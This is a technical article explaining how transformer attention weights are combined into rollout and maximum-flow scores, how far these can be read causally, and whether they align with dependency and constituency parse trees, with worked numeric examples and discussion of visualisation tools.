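# Attention flow in transformers as causal structure, and its alignment with syntactic parse trees

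## Attention, parse trees and the meanings of "causal"

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network can use these vectors to predict a word, answer a question or compare two sentences. Almost all current language models are transformers. Information passes from word to word through a mechanism called attention. When the network updates the vector for one word, it mixes in the vectors of other words, in proportions it computes afresh for every sentence. These proportions, called attention weights, lie between 0 and 1, and anyone with access to the network can print them out. Drawing these weights as lines between words, layer by layer, gives a graph from the input words to the output.

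A reader could reasonably expect the attention graph to show what causes what inside the model, so that a thick line marks a word that changes the result. They could also expect it to follow the syntax of the sentence, especially when the model condenses a whole sentence into one vector. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* that attention is the only step at which one word's vector influences another's, so any influence between words must have travelled along the graph's lines. Grammar describes which words combine with which, and a network that represents "dogs chase big cats" differently from "big dogs chase cats" needs something equivalent.

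Pandey (2023), in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models*, described what a syntactic pattern would look like. Words should combine within their own clause before they combine with distant words, and the subordinate word in a grammatical link should contribute more to the main word than the reverse. The thesis did not quantify either prediction. An attention graph could also be causally accurate but follow only word order, or it could match the grammar closely while the output depends on something else.

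### One layer, on four words

Given the sentence "dogs chase big cats", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each word is one token. Each token starts as a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the 2018 Google model that much of this research relies on. This vector is the sum of a learned vector for the word and an encoding of its position, which is needed because attention by itself doesn't account for word order.

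Xiao and Zhu (2023), in *Introduction to Transformers*, set out what happens next. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights, and values carry the content. To update "cats", the layer takes the dot product of the query of "cats" with the key of each of the four tokens and divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides it by the total, so that the results add up to 1. If the scores happened to be 0 for "dogs", 1 for "chase", 2 for "big" and 1 for "cats" itself, the attention weights would be 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. The layer adds up the four value vectors in those proportions, so "big" supplies a little over half of the mixture. For all tokens at once the computation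 is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. The softmax part is the attention matrix, here a table of four rows and four columns in which each row sums to 1.

A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each one is an attention head, with its own learned matrices and shorter vectors. The layer concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one more matrix. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention matrices for a single sentence. Half of the attention weight from "cats" may go to "big" in one matrix, and almost none in another.

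Two other parts of the layer affect how we can interpret the attention weights. The residual connection adds the attention mixture to the earlier vector for "cats", so the 0.20 that "cats" gives itself understates how much of its own content it retains. A feed-forward network (two linear transformations with a simple non-linear function between them) then transforms each token's vector separately, so no information passes between words at this stage. This network, which has its own residual connection, can amplify or cancel what attention brought in, and the attention weights don't reflect this.

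The next layer starts from vectors that are already mixtures, so any position that attends to "cats" in layer two also receives some information from "big". The weights of one layer therefore cannot show how much of an input word reaches the top layer, so researchers devised attention rollout and maximum-flow scores to combine weights across layers.

### Encoders, decoders and sentence embeddings

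BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can attend to every other token, to its left or right. The GPT models and today's chat models are decoders, which learn to predict the next word. Each token in a decoder may therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and a mask enforces this by setting the weights on later tokens to zero. In the four-word example, the mask sets six of the sixteen cells of the attention matrix to zero.

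In a decoder, "chase" cannot take in information from its object "cats", though "cats" can take in information from "chase". Pandey expected information to flow from the subordinate word to the main word. BERT allows this for every grammatical link, but a decoder allows it only where the subordinate word comes first, as with "dogs" and "chase". Findings about BERT therefore have to be tested again in chat models before we can assume they hold there.

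A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents the whole sentence. BERT's input starts with a special marker token that stands for no word, and researchers commonly use its final vector as the embedding. The usual alternative is to average the final vectors of all tokens. All the information about the words in the marker's vector must have arrived through attention, so the attention graph has a single end point. In an average, each word's final vector counts equally, however little attention weight it received from the other words. A decoder cannot use a marker at the start because information from later tokens could not reach it, so the embedding must come from the last token or an average.

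### Two parse trees for one sentence

Linguists write down syntax in two main ways. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes. That other word is usually called the head, but "governor" means the same and avoids confusion with attention heads, which are unrelated. One word, the root, has no governor. The table below shows the dependency tree for the example, with labels that *Dependency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) takes from Universal Dependencies, an annotation project covering more than 100 languages. The last column shows what a rule with no knowledge of grammar would give.

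| Word | Governor | Relation | Neighbour to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | chase | subject (nsubj) | chase |
| chase | none | root | big |
| big | cats | adjectival modifier (amod) | cats |
| cats | chase | object (obj) | none |

A constituency tree instead groups words into nested phrases. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, build such trees from rules like S → NP VP, which means that a sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP). In bracket form, the example is (S (NP dogs) (VP chase (NP big cats))).

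Both trees group "big" with "cats". The constituency tree also joins "chase" to "big cats" before adding "dogs", whereas the dependency tree attaches both "dogs" and "cats" directly to the verb. So "attention follows syntax" is a different prediction for each tree.

The trees used for comparison come from treebanks, collections of sentences with parses that people have drawn or corrected. Researchers often use the Penn Treebank of English, which consists of constituency trees, and derive dependency trees from it by rule. Some of the conventions are debatable, such as whether the preposition or the noun governs a phrase like "in Houston", so a mismatch between a model and a treebank may result from the convention.

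### Scores, and what a rule without grammar achieves

To compare attention with a dependency tree, researchers often turn the attention weights into a tree first. They choose the set of links that joins all the words without forming a loop and has the highest total weight. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that have the right governor in the resulting tree. Jurafsky and Martin count the root as an attachment, so a parse of a six-word sentence with one wrong governor scores 5/6.

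The undirected version, UUAS, is the share of the parse tree's links that the predicted tree also contains, ignoring which end of each link is the governor. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) made it a standard measure for language models. It suits attention fairly well because nothing in a transformer determines whether a governor should attend to its dependent or the reverse.

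For constituency trees the measure is bracketing F1. Precision P is the share of predicted phrases that are in the treebank's parse, recall R is the share of the treebank's phrases that are in the prediction, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If we count only groups of two or more words, the example has three phrases: "big cats", "chase big cats" and the whole sentence. A prediction containing only "big cats" and the whole sentence would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8.

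One can also skip the tree and add up the attention that falls on grammatical links. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, a survey by Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), calls this measure dependency alignment. In the invented numbers above, "cats" gives 0.73 of its weight to the two words it has links with, but equal weights for all four words would already give 0.50.

The same caution applies to all these scores. A rule that uses no grammar and links each word to the next gives dogs–chase, chase–big and big–cats for "dogs chase big cats". Two of the three true links are among these, so the rule's UUAS is 67%. When direction counts, the rule gets two of four attachments right if the right-hand neighbour is the governor, and none if the left-hand neighbour is. For constituency, a rule that always splits off the first word and groups the rest reproduces the parse of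 this sentence perfectly.

Such rules score lower on real sentences, but the drop is smaller than one might hope. On the Penn Treebank test set, Hewitt and Manning found that the left-to-right chain reaches a UUAS of 48.9%. Their structural probe is a linear transformation trained to make distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree. It reached 82.5% on BERT-large, but also 59.8% on a network with random, untrained weights on top of plain word vectors. A score of 55% or 60% is therefore weak evidence of syntax. Ignoring direction also raises the baseline a model has to beat. In the comparison in *Dependency Parsing with Dynamic Bayesian Network*, the neighbour rule scores 34% with direction and 57% without.

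Average scores also hide the effect of distance. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the scores of structural probes by grammatical relation and by the number of words between two linked words. In all five models tested, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter decoder GPT-J, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. Links between two clauses, such as the one from a main verb to the verb of a "because" clause, were among the worst. Models thus do best on short links, which a neighbour rule can also get right, so long links are a better test of a claim about syntax. However, distance predicted accuracy almost perfectly for some relations and poorly for others.

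### Four things called causal

The most common use of "causal" in this field has little to do with cause and effect. A "causal language model" is a decoder, and the "causal mask" is the rule that no token may draw on later ones. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives "causal" as another name for left-to-right language modelling. The mask prevents later words from influencing the vectors of earlier ones, but it doesn't show which of the links it permits matter.

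An experimenter finds causal effects inside the model by intervention, which means changing one component, letting the rest run and measuring how the output changes. In ablation, the experimenter removes something. For instance, they could set the weight that "cats" gives "big" to zero and see how far the sentence embedding moves. In activation patching, they copy internal states from one run into another. Pandey describes a version called causal tracing for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture. The experimenter runs the model normally, runs it again with the picture corrupted, and copies states from the first run into the second. States that restore the right answer have a causal effect on it.

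Whether the attention graph is causal depends on effects of this sort. The dispute is over whether the size of a nonzero weight shows how much the direct route between two words matters, and the weights from a single run can't settle that. Nobody disputes that a weight of zero closes the direct route in that head.

Rohekar and colleagues use "causal" in yet another sense, to describe a graph of causes among the words as data. They start from a structural causal model, in which each variable Xᵢ takes the value fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), so it depends on its direct causes Paᵢ and a hidden factor Uᵢ of its own. The variables are the tokens of a sequence. They claim that one can use the last layer's attention matrix to recover a set of causal graphs compatible with the process that produced the sequence. This process is easier to picture for a customer's purchases, where buying a camera may lead to buying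 a lens, than for a sentence, where it would be whatever led the writer to these words. They must assume that such a process lies behind every training sequence. They also use the graphs to explain models' outputs, which requires a further step from how the data arose to how the model processes it.

Finally, a parse tree can serve as a causal model of how an embedding is composed. In *Syntax-guided Neural Module Distillation to Probe Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Pandey (2023) built a small network for each sentence in the shape of its constituency tree, with one module for each grammar rule, and trained it to imitate a transformer's embedding of the sentence. In the example, one module would combine "big" with "cats", the next would add "chase" and the last would add "dogs". Pandey interprets a closer imitation as meaning that the tree is a better causal model. The test is indirect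 because two systems can compute similar vectors in different ways, and Pandey's thesis concedes that success would not prove that the transformer composes the sentence this way internally.

The question about syntax involves this last sense of "causal" when it concerns sentence embeddings. Comparing attention weights with a treebank requires no notion of cause, since it only checks whether the two structures match. But when Pandey asks whether attention flow "seen as its causal structure" aligns with syntax, the answer also depends on whether the weights reflect causal effects. If they are a poor guide to those effects, even a perfect match with the parse tree would not show how the model composes the sentence.

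## How attention flow is computed from attention weights

Above the first layer of a transformer, each position's vector already mixes information from several input words, so an attention weight on a position can't be read as a weight on a single word. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to convert weights on positions into weights on input words.

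Their main test model was a small encoder with six layers of eight heads, which they trained to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key", despite the plural "cabinets" in between. The model was right 96% of the time. But in the examples they plotted, the marker token used for the prediction spread its attention almost evenly over all positions above layer three. Information from different positions has already mixed by then, so an even spread is little evidence of which words mattered.

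Both methods need only the attention weights from a single run of the model. Attention rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information that passes along an edge of the graph, while the maximum-flow score treats it as the edge's capacity. Abnar and Zuidema call the maximum-flow score "attention flow", which is easy to confuse with the passage of information in general.

### Building the graph

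The graph has a node for each input token and for each token at every layer. Edges connect each node to the nodes in the layer below.

A layer has one attention matrix per head, but each line in the graph has only one weight, so Abnar and Zuidema average the heads. In a layer with two heads, if the attention weight from "cats" to "big" is 0.9 in one head and 0.1 in the other, the graph uses 0.5. They also describe a version for studying a single head, which uses that head's matrix in its layer and the averaged matrices in all layers below. It averages the lower layers because all their heads contribute to the vectors that the single head takes as input.

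The residual connection comes next. Write V for the vectors that enter a layer and W for its averaged attention matrix. If attention simply mixed these vectors, the layer would produce

V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I add up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Every token now keeps at least half of its own earlier content, and the other half follows the attention weights.

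### Rollout and maximum flow on three words

Suppose a two-layer model processes the sentence "dogs chase cats", and the matrix of layer one after the residual step is as follows. Each row gives one token's weights on the three input words.

| Layer 1 | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| chase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| cats | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In layer two, "chase" attends only to "cats", so its raw attention row is (0, 0, 1). The residual step turns this into (0, 0.5, 0.5). How much of each input word has reached "chase" after both layers?

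Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. "Dogs" can reach the top only through the middle "chase", which gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The word "chase" has two paths, one through its own position and one through "cats", which give 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. For "cats" the sum is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. Matrix multiplication does this for all tokens at once, so for a model with L layers the rollout matrix is

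R = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1)

and each of its rows again adds up to 1.

The maximum-flow score is the most flow that can pass between the top "chase" and one input word when no edge carries more than its weight and everything that enters a node in between leaves it again. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-weight edge. The path for "dogs" has weights of 0.5 and 0.3, so its score is 0.3. "Chase" has two paths that carry 0.5 each, so it scores 1.0. "Cats" gets 0.1 through the middle "chase" and 0.5 through its own position, for a score of 0.6. In larger graphs, several paths may share an edge, so one can't just add them up and needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

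| Score for the top "chase" | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention rollout | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Maximum flow | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Maximum flow, divided by its sum | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Both methods make "chase" the largest source of its own final vector, whereas the raw layer-two weights would make "cats" the only source. In the rollout, "chase" contributes 0.55, of which 0.25 passes through "cats". "Dogs" also contributes, even though it gets no weight in layer two, because "chase" already attended to it in layer one.

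The maximum-flow scores add up to 1.9 because the method computes each word's flow separately, as if that word could use the full capacity of every connection. Dividing the scores by their sum gives values close to the rollout scores in this example, but the two methods can differ more in deeper models. A path with a weight of 0.5 in each of twelve layers contributes only about 0.0002 to the rollout but can carry a flow of 0.5. Abnar and Zuidema observed that maximum flow tends to spread the score over a set of important words, whereas rollout concentrates it on fewer. In their verb model, both scores correlated better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out words.

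Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for maximum flow, where d here is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for maximum flow. The rollout figure fits the case of following a single top token; ordinary multiplication of whole matrices takes about n³ steps per layer. The difference is manageable for a ten-word sentence. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, measured 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for their version of the maximum-flow score.

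### What the graph leaves out

The equation V + WV leaves out the value and output matrices, so it treats attention as if it passed on whole vectors unchanged. A weight of 0.5 on a token whose value vector is close to zero contributes almost nothing, but it counts as much in the graph as any other weight of 0.5. Later methods correct for this. Real contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out, but attention weights are never negative, so in a rollout they can only add up.

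The graph omits the feed-forward networks and the normalisation steps that rescale each token's vector. Averaging the heads discards the spread of their weights, and also any difference in the information they extract from the same word, since each head has its own value matrix.

The equal split between the residual connection and attention is an assumption too. It comes from writing the layer as V + WV, not from measuring a model. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a separate split for each layer, estimated from the vectors on the two branches during an ordinary run. Across 30 combinations of decoder and dataset, this brought the rollout about 85% closer to the measured influence of each position than the equal split did. For models with rotary position encodings, the matrices also accounted for the value and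 output projections. Because the result concerns averages over many texts, it shows that the equal split distorts how influence varies with position, but not that the adjusted rollout picks out the right word in a given sentence.

### Are maximum-flow scores Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, tried to give the maximum-flow score a stronger theoretical basis using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. A game has a set of players and a payoff v(S) for every group S of them. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. It is the only way to divide the whole payoff that gives nothing to players who never add anything, gives equal shares to players who always add the same amount,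 and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games. Calculating it exactly for n players usually requires the payoffs of all 2ⁿ groups.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a game whose players are the n token positions of a single layer. A maximum-flow algorithm runs once on the complete graph and produces a flow f. The payoff v(S) is the part of this flow that passes through the positions in S. They claim that each player's Shapley value is then its total outflow.

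Positions in the same layer have no connections to one another, so blocking one removes its own outflow and leaves the others unchanged. Each player therefore adds the same amount to every group it joins, and its average contribution equals that amount. This argument fails for players in different layers, because blocking a position upstream would also cut the flow through positions downstream.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that positions in the same layer still compete for capacity further along. The example shows how. At most 1.0 can flow between the top "chase" and all the input words together, and the word "chase" can account for all of it. If one works out the maximum flow afresh for every group, "dogs" adds 0.3 to an empty group and nothing to a group that already contains "chase". Its contribution is not constant, and averaging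 over the six possible orders gives Shapley values of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.30, not 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6. (That these equal the rollout scores is a coincidence, which depends on the two weights of 0.5 in layer two.)

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid this by calculating the flow only once, but then the scores depend on which flow the algorithm finds. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht note that a graph can have infinitely many maximum flows. In one maximum flow for the example, 0.3 comes from "dogs", 0.7 from "chase" and nothing from "cats". In another, nothing comes from "dogs", 0.4 from "chase" and 0.6 from "cats". Both total 1.0, so the score for "cats" can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Since Shapley values are unique, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that the 2021 scores are not well defined. This objection does not apply to Abnar and Zuidema's original scores, because they are calculated separately for each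 word, and the maximum flow between two nodes has a single value even when several routings achieve it.

Two papers propose repairs. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity, so exactly one flow is optimal. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each word and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. Each score is then a Shapley value, though "trivially" so, as they note. This definition turns any list of numbers into Shapley values, including the rollout scores that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say cannot be Shapley values.

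So the result is only as meaningful as the payoff, which in all these versions is flow in the graph. None of the games involves running the model on part of a sentence to see what it predicts. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that their payoff doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct, but they believe it reflects the model's confidence. That is hard to defend when the flow ends at one token, such as the marker used for a sentence embedding. Every row of weights adds up to 1, so the total flow is 1.0 for every sentence, however confident the model is. The guarantee that useless players score zero applies to words that carry no flow, but those words may still affect the prediction.

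### Decoders and the pull of the first token

Abnar and Zuidema developed attention rollout and attention flow for encoders and warned that both would favour early tokens in a decoder. For example, if each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it, the rows of each layer's attention matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Ignoring the residual connection, the last token's rollout is equal across all three tokens after one layer. After two layers it is (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), although no weight depends on what the words are. This happens because the second layer combines representations that already include contributions from earlier tokens, while the first token's representation includes only its own.

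*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for this in long texts. If x is a token's place in the text, running from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, its influence on the last token after H layers of equal attention is proportional to

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

which is flat for one layer and grows without limit towards the start of the text for two or more. The weights don't have to be equal for this to happen. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) contains a proof that, without residual connections, the content of every token in a decoder converges exponentially on the first token as depth increases.

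Residual connections slow the drift because each token keeps more of its own content, and position encodings that favour recent words also counteract it. In the models that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied, the combination often produced a U-shape, with the most influence at the two ends of the text. They also analysed the limit of infinitely many layers, assuming that the model's matrices stay within fixed bounds. In this limit, later tokens keep some influence only if the attention shares of all the layers have a finite sum. The standard rollout uses a fixed share of one half, so the sum is infinite and all the influence ends up on the first token.

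Metzger and colleagues adapted the maximum-flow score to decoders. Their graph follows the decoder's mask, and the flow ends at the last position, where the model predicts the next word from the top-layer vector. For translation models, which combine an encoder with a decoder, they connect the encoder's final layer to every layer of the decoder. Early tokens have more routes to the last position than late ones. Metzger and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores so that, if all weights were equal, a token's score would not depend on its position.

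This corrects for the shape of the graph but not for what the model has learned. Metzger and colleagues still found that the first token, whatever it was, contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and the dialogue model DialoGPT. This matters for anyone looking for syntax in a decoder, because English subjects usually come early in the sentence, so a bias toward the first token can look like a bias toward the subject.

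### What happens to rollout in deep models

Encoders have no mask and no built-in preference for the first word, but their rollout loses information in another way. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, treat the rollout matrix as an operator that averages, and ask how different its rows still are after many layers. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the total difference between the two most dissimilar rows:

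κ(R) = ½ · max over i and k of Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

κ is 1 if two tokens draw on entirely different words and 0 if all tokens draw on the same words in the same proportions. In layer one of the example, "dogs" and "cats" have the most dissimilar rows, and κ is 0.6. Biccari and colleagues prove that the total difference between any row and the average of all rows is at most 2κ, so every row is close to the average when κ is small.

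How fast κ falls depends on the layers. The coefficient of a product of matrices of this kind is at most the product of their coefficients. If a layer's raw attention has coefficient κ(W), its coefficient after the residual step is at most ½(1 + κ(W)). If κ(W) were 0.6 in each of twelve layers, each layer's coefficient after the residual step would be at most 0.8, and the rollout's would be at most 0.8¹², or about 0.07.

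The estimate for a single layer can be too high. In layer one of the example, raw attention has a coefficient of 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.9, but the true value is 0.6. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, proved that the estimate is exact if and only if there is a pair of maximally dissimilar tokens in which each attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. "Chase" and "cats" do not meet this condition, because "cats" gives "chase" all of its raw attention and "chase" gives itself only 0.2. In the trained encoders RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the condition held for practically every input and layer when Rola left out the special marker tokens. The layer-by-layer estimates for such models therefore cannot be improved. The rollout as a whole may still contract much faster than the product of these estimates suggests, since the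 coefficient of a product of matrices is usually well below the product of their coefficients.

Biccari and colleagues measured the contraction in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with three layers, 0.0008 with eleven, and 0.0000015 with twenty. The models explained 69 to 70% of the variance in age at every depth. They average all their tokens before making a prediction, so keeping the tokens distinct matters less than in a language model, which has to fill in different words at different positions. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how small the coefficient gets in BERT.

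The profile that all the rows approach depends on training as well as architecture. It was about eight times as far from uniform in the trained models as in models with random weights. But the ranking of the 72 measurements by rollout had almost no correlation with their ranking by estimated contribution to the prediction, although the two rankings shared at least half of their top six on average. Biccari and colleagues say that rollout describes how attention spreads information, and explicitly do not present it as a causal explanation of the model's output.

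Contraction makes the rows of a deep model's rollout matrix nearly identical, so the matrix can't represent a dependency tree, in which different words have different governors. Single layers, or rollouts over a few layers, are therefore more promising for comparison with parse trees. For a sentence embedding, rollout yields only one row of scores. If the embedding is the average of the final vectors, that row is the average of the rollout matrix's rows. It gives each word's share in the embedding but not the order in which the words combined, and different parse trees can have the same shares.

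## Diagrams of attention flow and what can be read from them

Unlike a rollout or maximum-flow score, a diagram can show each layer separately, so readers can check whether "big" reaches "cats" before "cats" reaches "chase". Diagrams are also easy to make. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, notes that people still widely use attention weights for debugging, but calls pictures of raw attention unreliable as causal explanations.

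### Heat maps, lines and rings

The simplest diagram is a heat map of one head, which shows each number in the attention matrix as a colour. BERT-base needs 144 of these for one sentence. A heat map can also show scores combined across heads and layers, and different ways of combining them can give different results. Abnar and Zuidema gave BERT the sentence "Mary convinced John of … love" with the pronoun hidden, and mapped how much the hidden position drew on each of the two names. Only the maximum-flow map agreed with the pronoun BERT preferred. For "The author talked to Sara about … book", both the maximum-flow and rollout maps agreed with BERT's preference.

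*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source tool that displays a sentence twice, in two columns. Lines run from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. Vig used this view to find heads in GPT-2 and BERT that link list items, pairs of brackets, or subjects and verbs. A second view shows every head as a thumbnail.

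A third view shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decreased with distance, and found that all tokens except the first had almost the same query, so the weights depended little on the words themselves. Like the neighbour rule, such a head will connect many grammatically related words even though its weights don't depend on grammar.

BertViz was still one of the standard examples in *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models. The survey also describes exBERT, which adds a search for similar tokens in a large collection of text.

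Stacking such drawings, one per layer, shows the whole attention graph. Most of the possible lines must be left out, because ten tokens and twelve layers of twelve heads give 14,400 weights, or 1,200 even after averaging the heads in each layer.

The tool in *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) chooses which lines to draw by working backwards from the final vector of BERT's marker token. It adds a token from the layer below if at least one head gives that token more weight than a user-adjustable threshold, then repeats the step for each token added. It draws the graph as rings, with the marker in the centre and the earliest layers on the outside. Despite its name, the tool is unrelated to the maximum-flow score.

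Attention Flows is mainly for comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Turquoise marks attention found only in the original model, purple marks attention found only in the fine-tuned model, and orange marks attention found in both. In one example, the task was to decide whether two sentences about a court case meant the same thing. Only the fine-tuned model attended to the phrases where the sentences differed.

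DeRose and colleagues regard several paths between two tokens as strong evidence of influence. But the number of paths depends on the threshold, and they did not intervene on any path to see whether the model's answer changed. They collected feedback from three language researchers and seven crowdsourced participants, and all seven participants thought the fine-tuned model attended better to details relevant to the task. This suggests that people can read the display, but it isn't evidence that those details produced the model's answers.

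### Pandey's tool and its two predictions

Pandey used a layered diagram to look for syntax directly. The thesis's experiment with tree-shaped networks could not show how the transformer itself composes a sentence, so Pandey built a tool to inspect the transformer's attention flow.

The tool runs a sentence through BERT and averages the twelve heads of each layer into one matrix. It then draws a line from a word up to another word in the next layer if the averaged weight is more than two standard deviations above that layer's mean. Thicker lines show larger weights, and the colour only identifies the word that receives the information. Following the lines down from a word at the top shows which words contributed to it and in what order. Pandey cites Abnar and Zuidema for the idea of attention flow, but the lines show each layer's averaged weights, not maximum-flow scores, so the reader has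 to combine them across layers by eye.

Pandey's first prediction is that words combine within their own clause before they combine with distant words. In most sentences this is hard to distinguish from a preference for neighbours, since the words of a clause usually stand together. A sentence like "dogs that chase cats sleep" can distinguish them, because "cats" and "sleep" are neighbours in different clauses, while "dogs" and "sleep" are the subject and verb of the same clause. If clauses matter, "dogs" should reach "sleep" in a lower layer than "cats" does. If only closeness matters, "cats" should reach "sleep" in the lower layer.

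The second prediction is that dependents contribute more to the head of a clause (its verb, in most analyses) than the verb contributes to them. So in "dogs chase cats", the line from "dogs" up to "chase" should be thicker than the line from "chase" up to "dogs". But each word's attention weights sum to 1, so a verb with several dependents has to divide its attention among them. Suppose "chase" gives a weight of 0.4 to each noun, and each noun gives 0.5 to "chase". Each noun then contributes less to the verb than the verb contributes to it, which contradicts the prediction. Yet the two nouns together contribute 0.8 of the verb's mixture, while the verb contributes only 0.5 of each noun's. The thesis doesn't specify which comparison counts.

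It also doesn't report any result for either prediction. Pandey shows diagrams of only two sentences, with no count over a treebank and no comparison with a rule that links neighbouring words. The tool was a way to gain intuition before using causal tracing, the more rigorous method described earlier, and the two diagrams are not evidence for or against syntax in BERT's attention.

### How the settings change the picture

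Some of what appears in a diagram like Pandey's comes from the arithmetic of the threshold. Every row of an attention matrix adds up to 1, so with n tokens the mean weight is always 1/n. Now take the sharpest pattern possible, in which every token gives all its weight to one token. The standard deviation is then √(n−1)/n, and the cut-off is

(1 + 2√(n−1)) / n

For four tokens, this cut-off is 1.12, so the diagram would be empty because no weight can exceed 1. Lines first appear with six tokens, where the cut-off is 0.91. At most a fifth of the numbers in any list can lie at least two standard deviations above the mean, so the rule limits how many links a diagram can show, regardless of the model's weights.

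The opposite happens in a layer with almost uniform weights. The standard deviation is tiny, so small fluctuations can pass the cut-off and be drawn as lines. Abnar and Zuidema's small model had nearly uniform weights in its upper layers, and a diagram of them could still look structured.

Averaging the heads loses more information. Suppose a layer has twelve heads and the input has ten tokens, including the start marker. One head is a perfect syntactic head and puts 0.91 of each token's attention weight on its governor. (The root and the marker have no governor, so their 0.91 can go to any one word.) The other eleven heads put most of their weight on the marker.

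| Weight that each token gives to | Syntactic head | Each of the 11 other heads | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| its governor | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.122 |
| the marker | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| each of the eight other tokens | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.047 |

The averaged weights have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.137, so a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean is 0.374. The diagram then shows ten lines to the marker and none of the ten grammatical links, although one head attends along all of them. If we leave out the weights on the marker and apply the same rule to the rest, the cut-off falls to 0.102 and all ten links from the syntactic head appear.

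Specialised heads of this kind exist, at least for word order. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows a head in GPT-2 that attends mainly to the previous token. Tokens that absorb weight exist too. Vig observed that many GPT-2 heads with a clear pattern also attend to the first token of the text, and interpreted this as "null attention". A head's weights must add up to 1, so it has to put weight on some token even if none is relevant. Pandey describes no special treatment for such tokens.

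The rule in Attention Flows avoids the averaging problem. With a threshold of 0.6, it would draw only the ten links from the syntactic head. But a pair of tokens can pass the threshold in any of the twelve heads, and the head where it passes may contribute very little to the layer's output.

The residual connection is hard to show in any of these diagrams. Pandey's tool and Attention Flows both draw only attention weights, so a word that no other word attends to seems to vanish, even though the residual connection carries its content upwards. Adding the connection with Abnar and Zuidema's equal split can push links between different words below the cut-off. If ten tokens attend equally to one another, each token's link to itself rises to 0.55 and its other links drop to 0.05. The cut-off is then 0.40, so the diagram shows only ten vertical lines. Links between different words would need a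 separate threshold.

### Drawing contributions instead of weights

Several newer tools draw an estimate of how much each token contributes to the next vector. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the fact that each vector y in a transformer is a sum of incoming vectors. For attention, each incoming vector is the attention weight multiplied by what the head extracts from the token, using its value and output matrices. They score an incoming vector z by how much closer it brings us to the sum:

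max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

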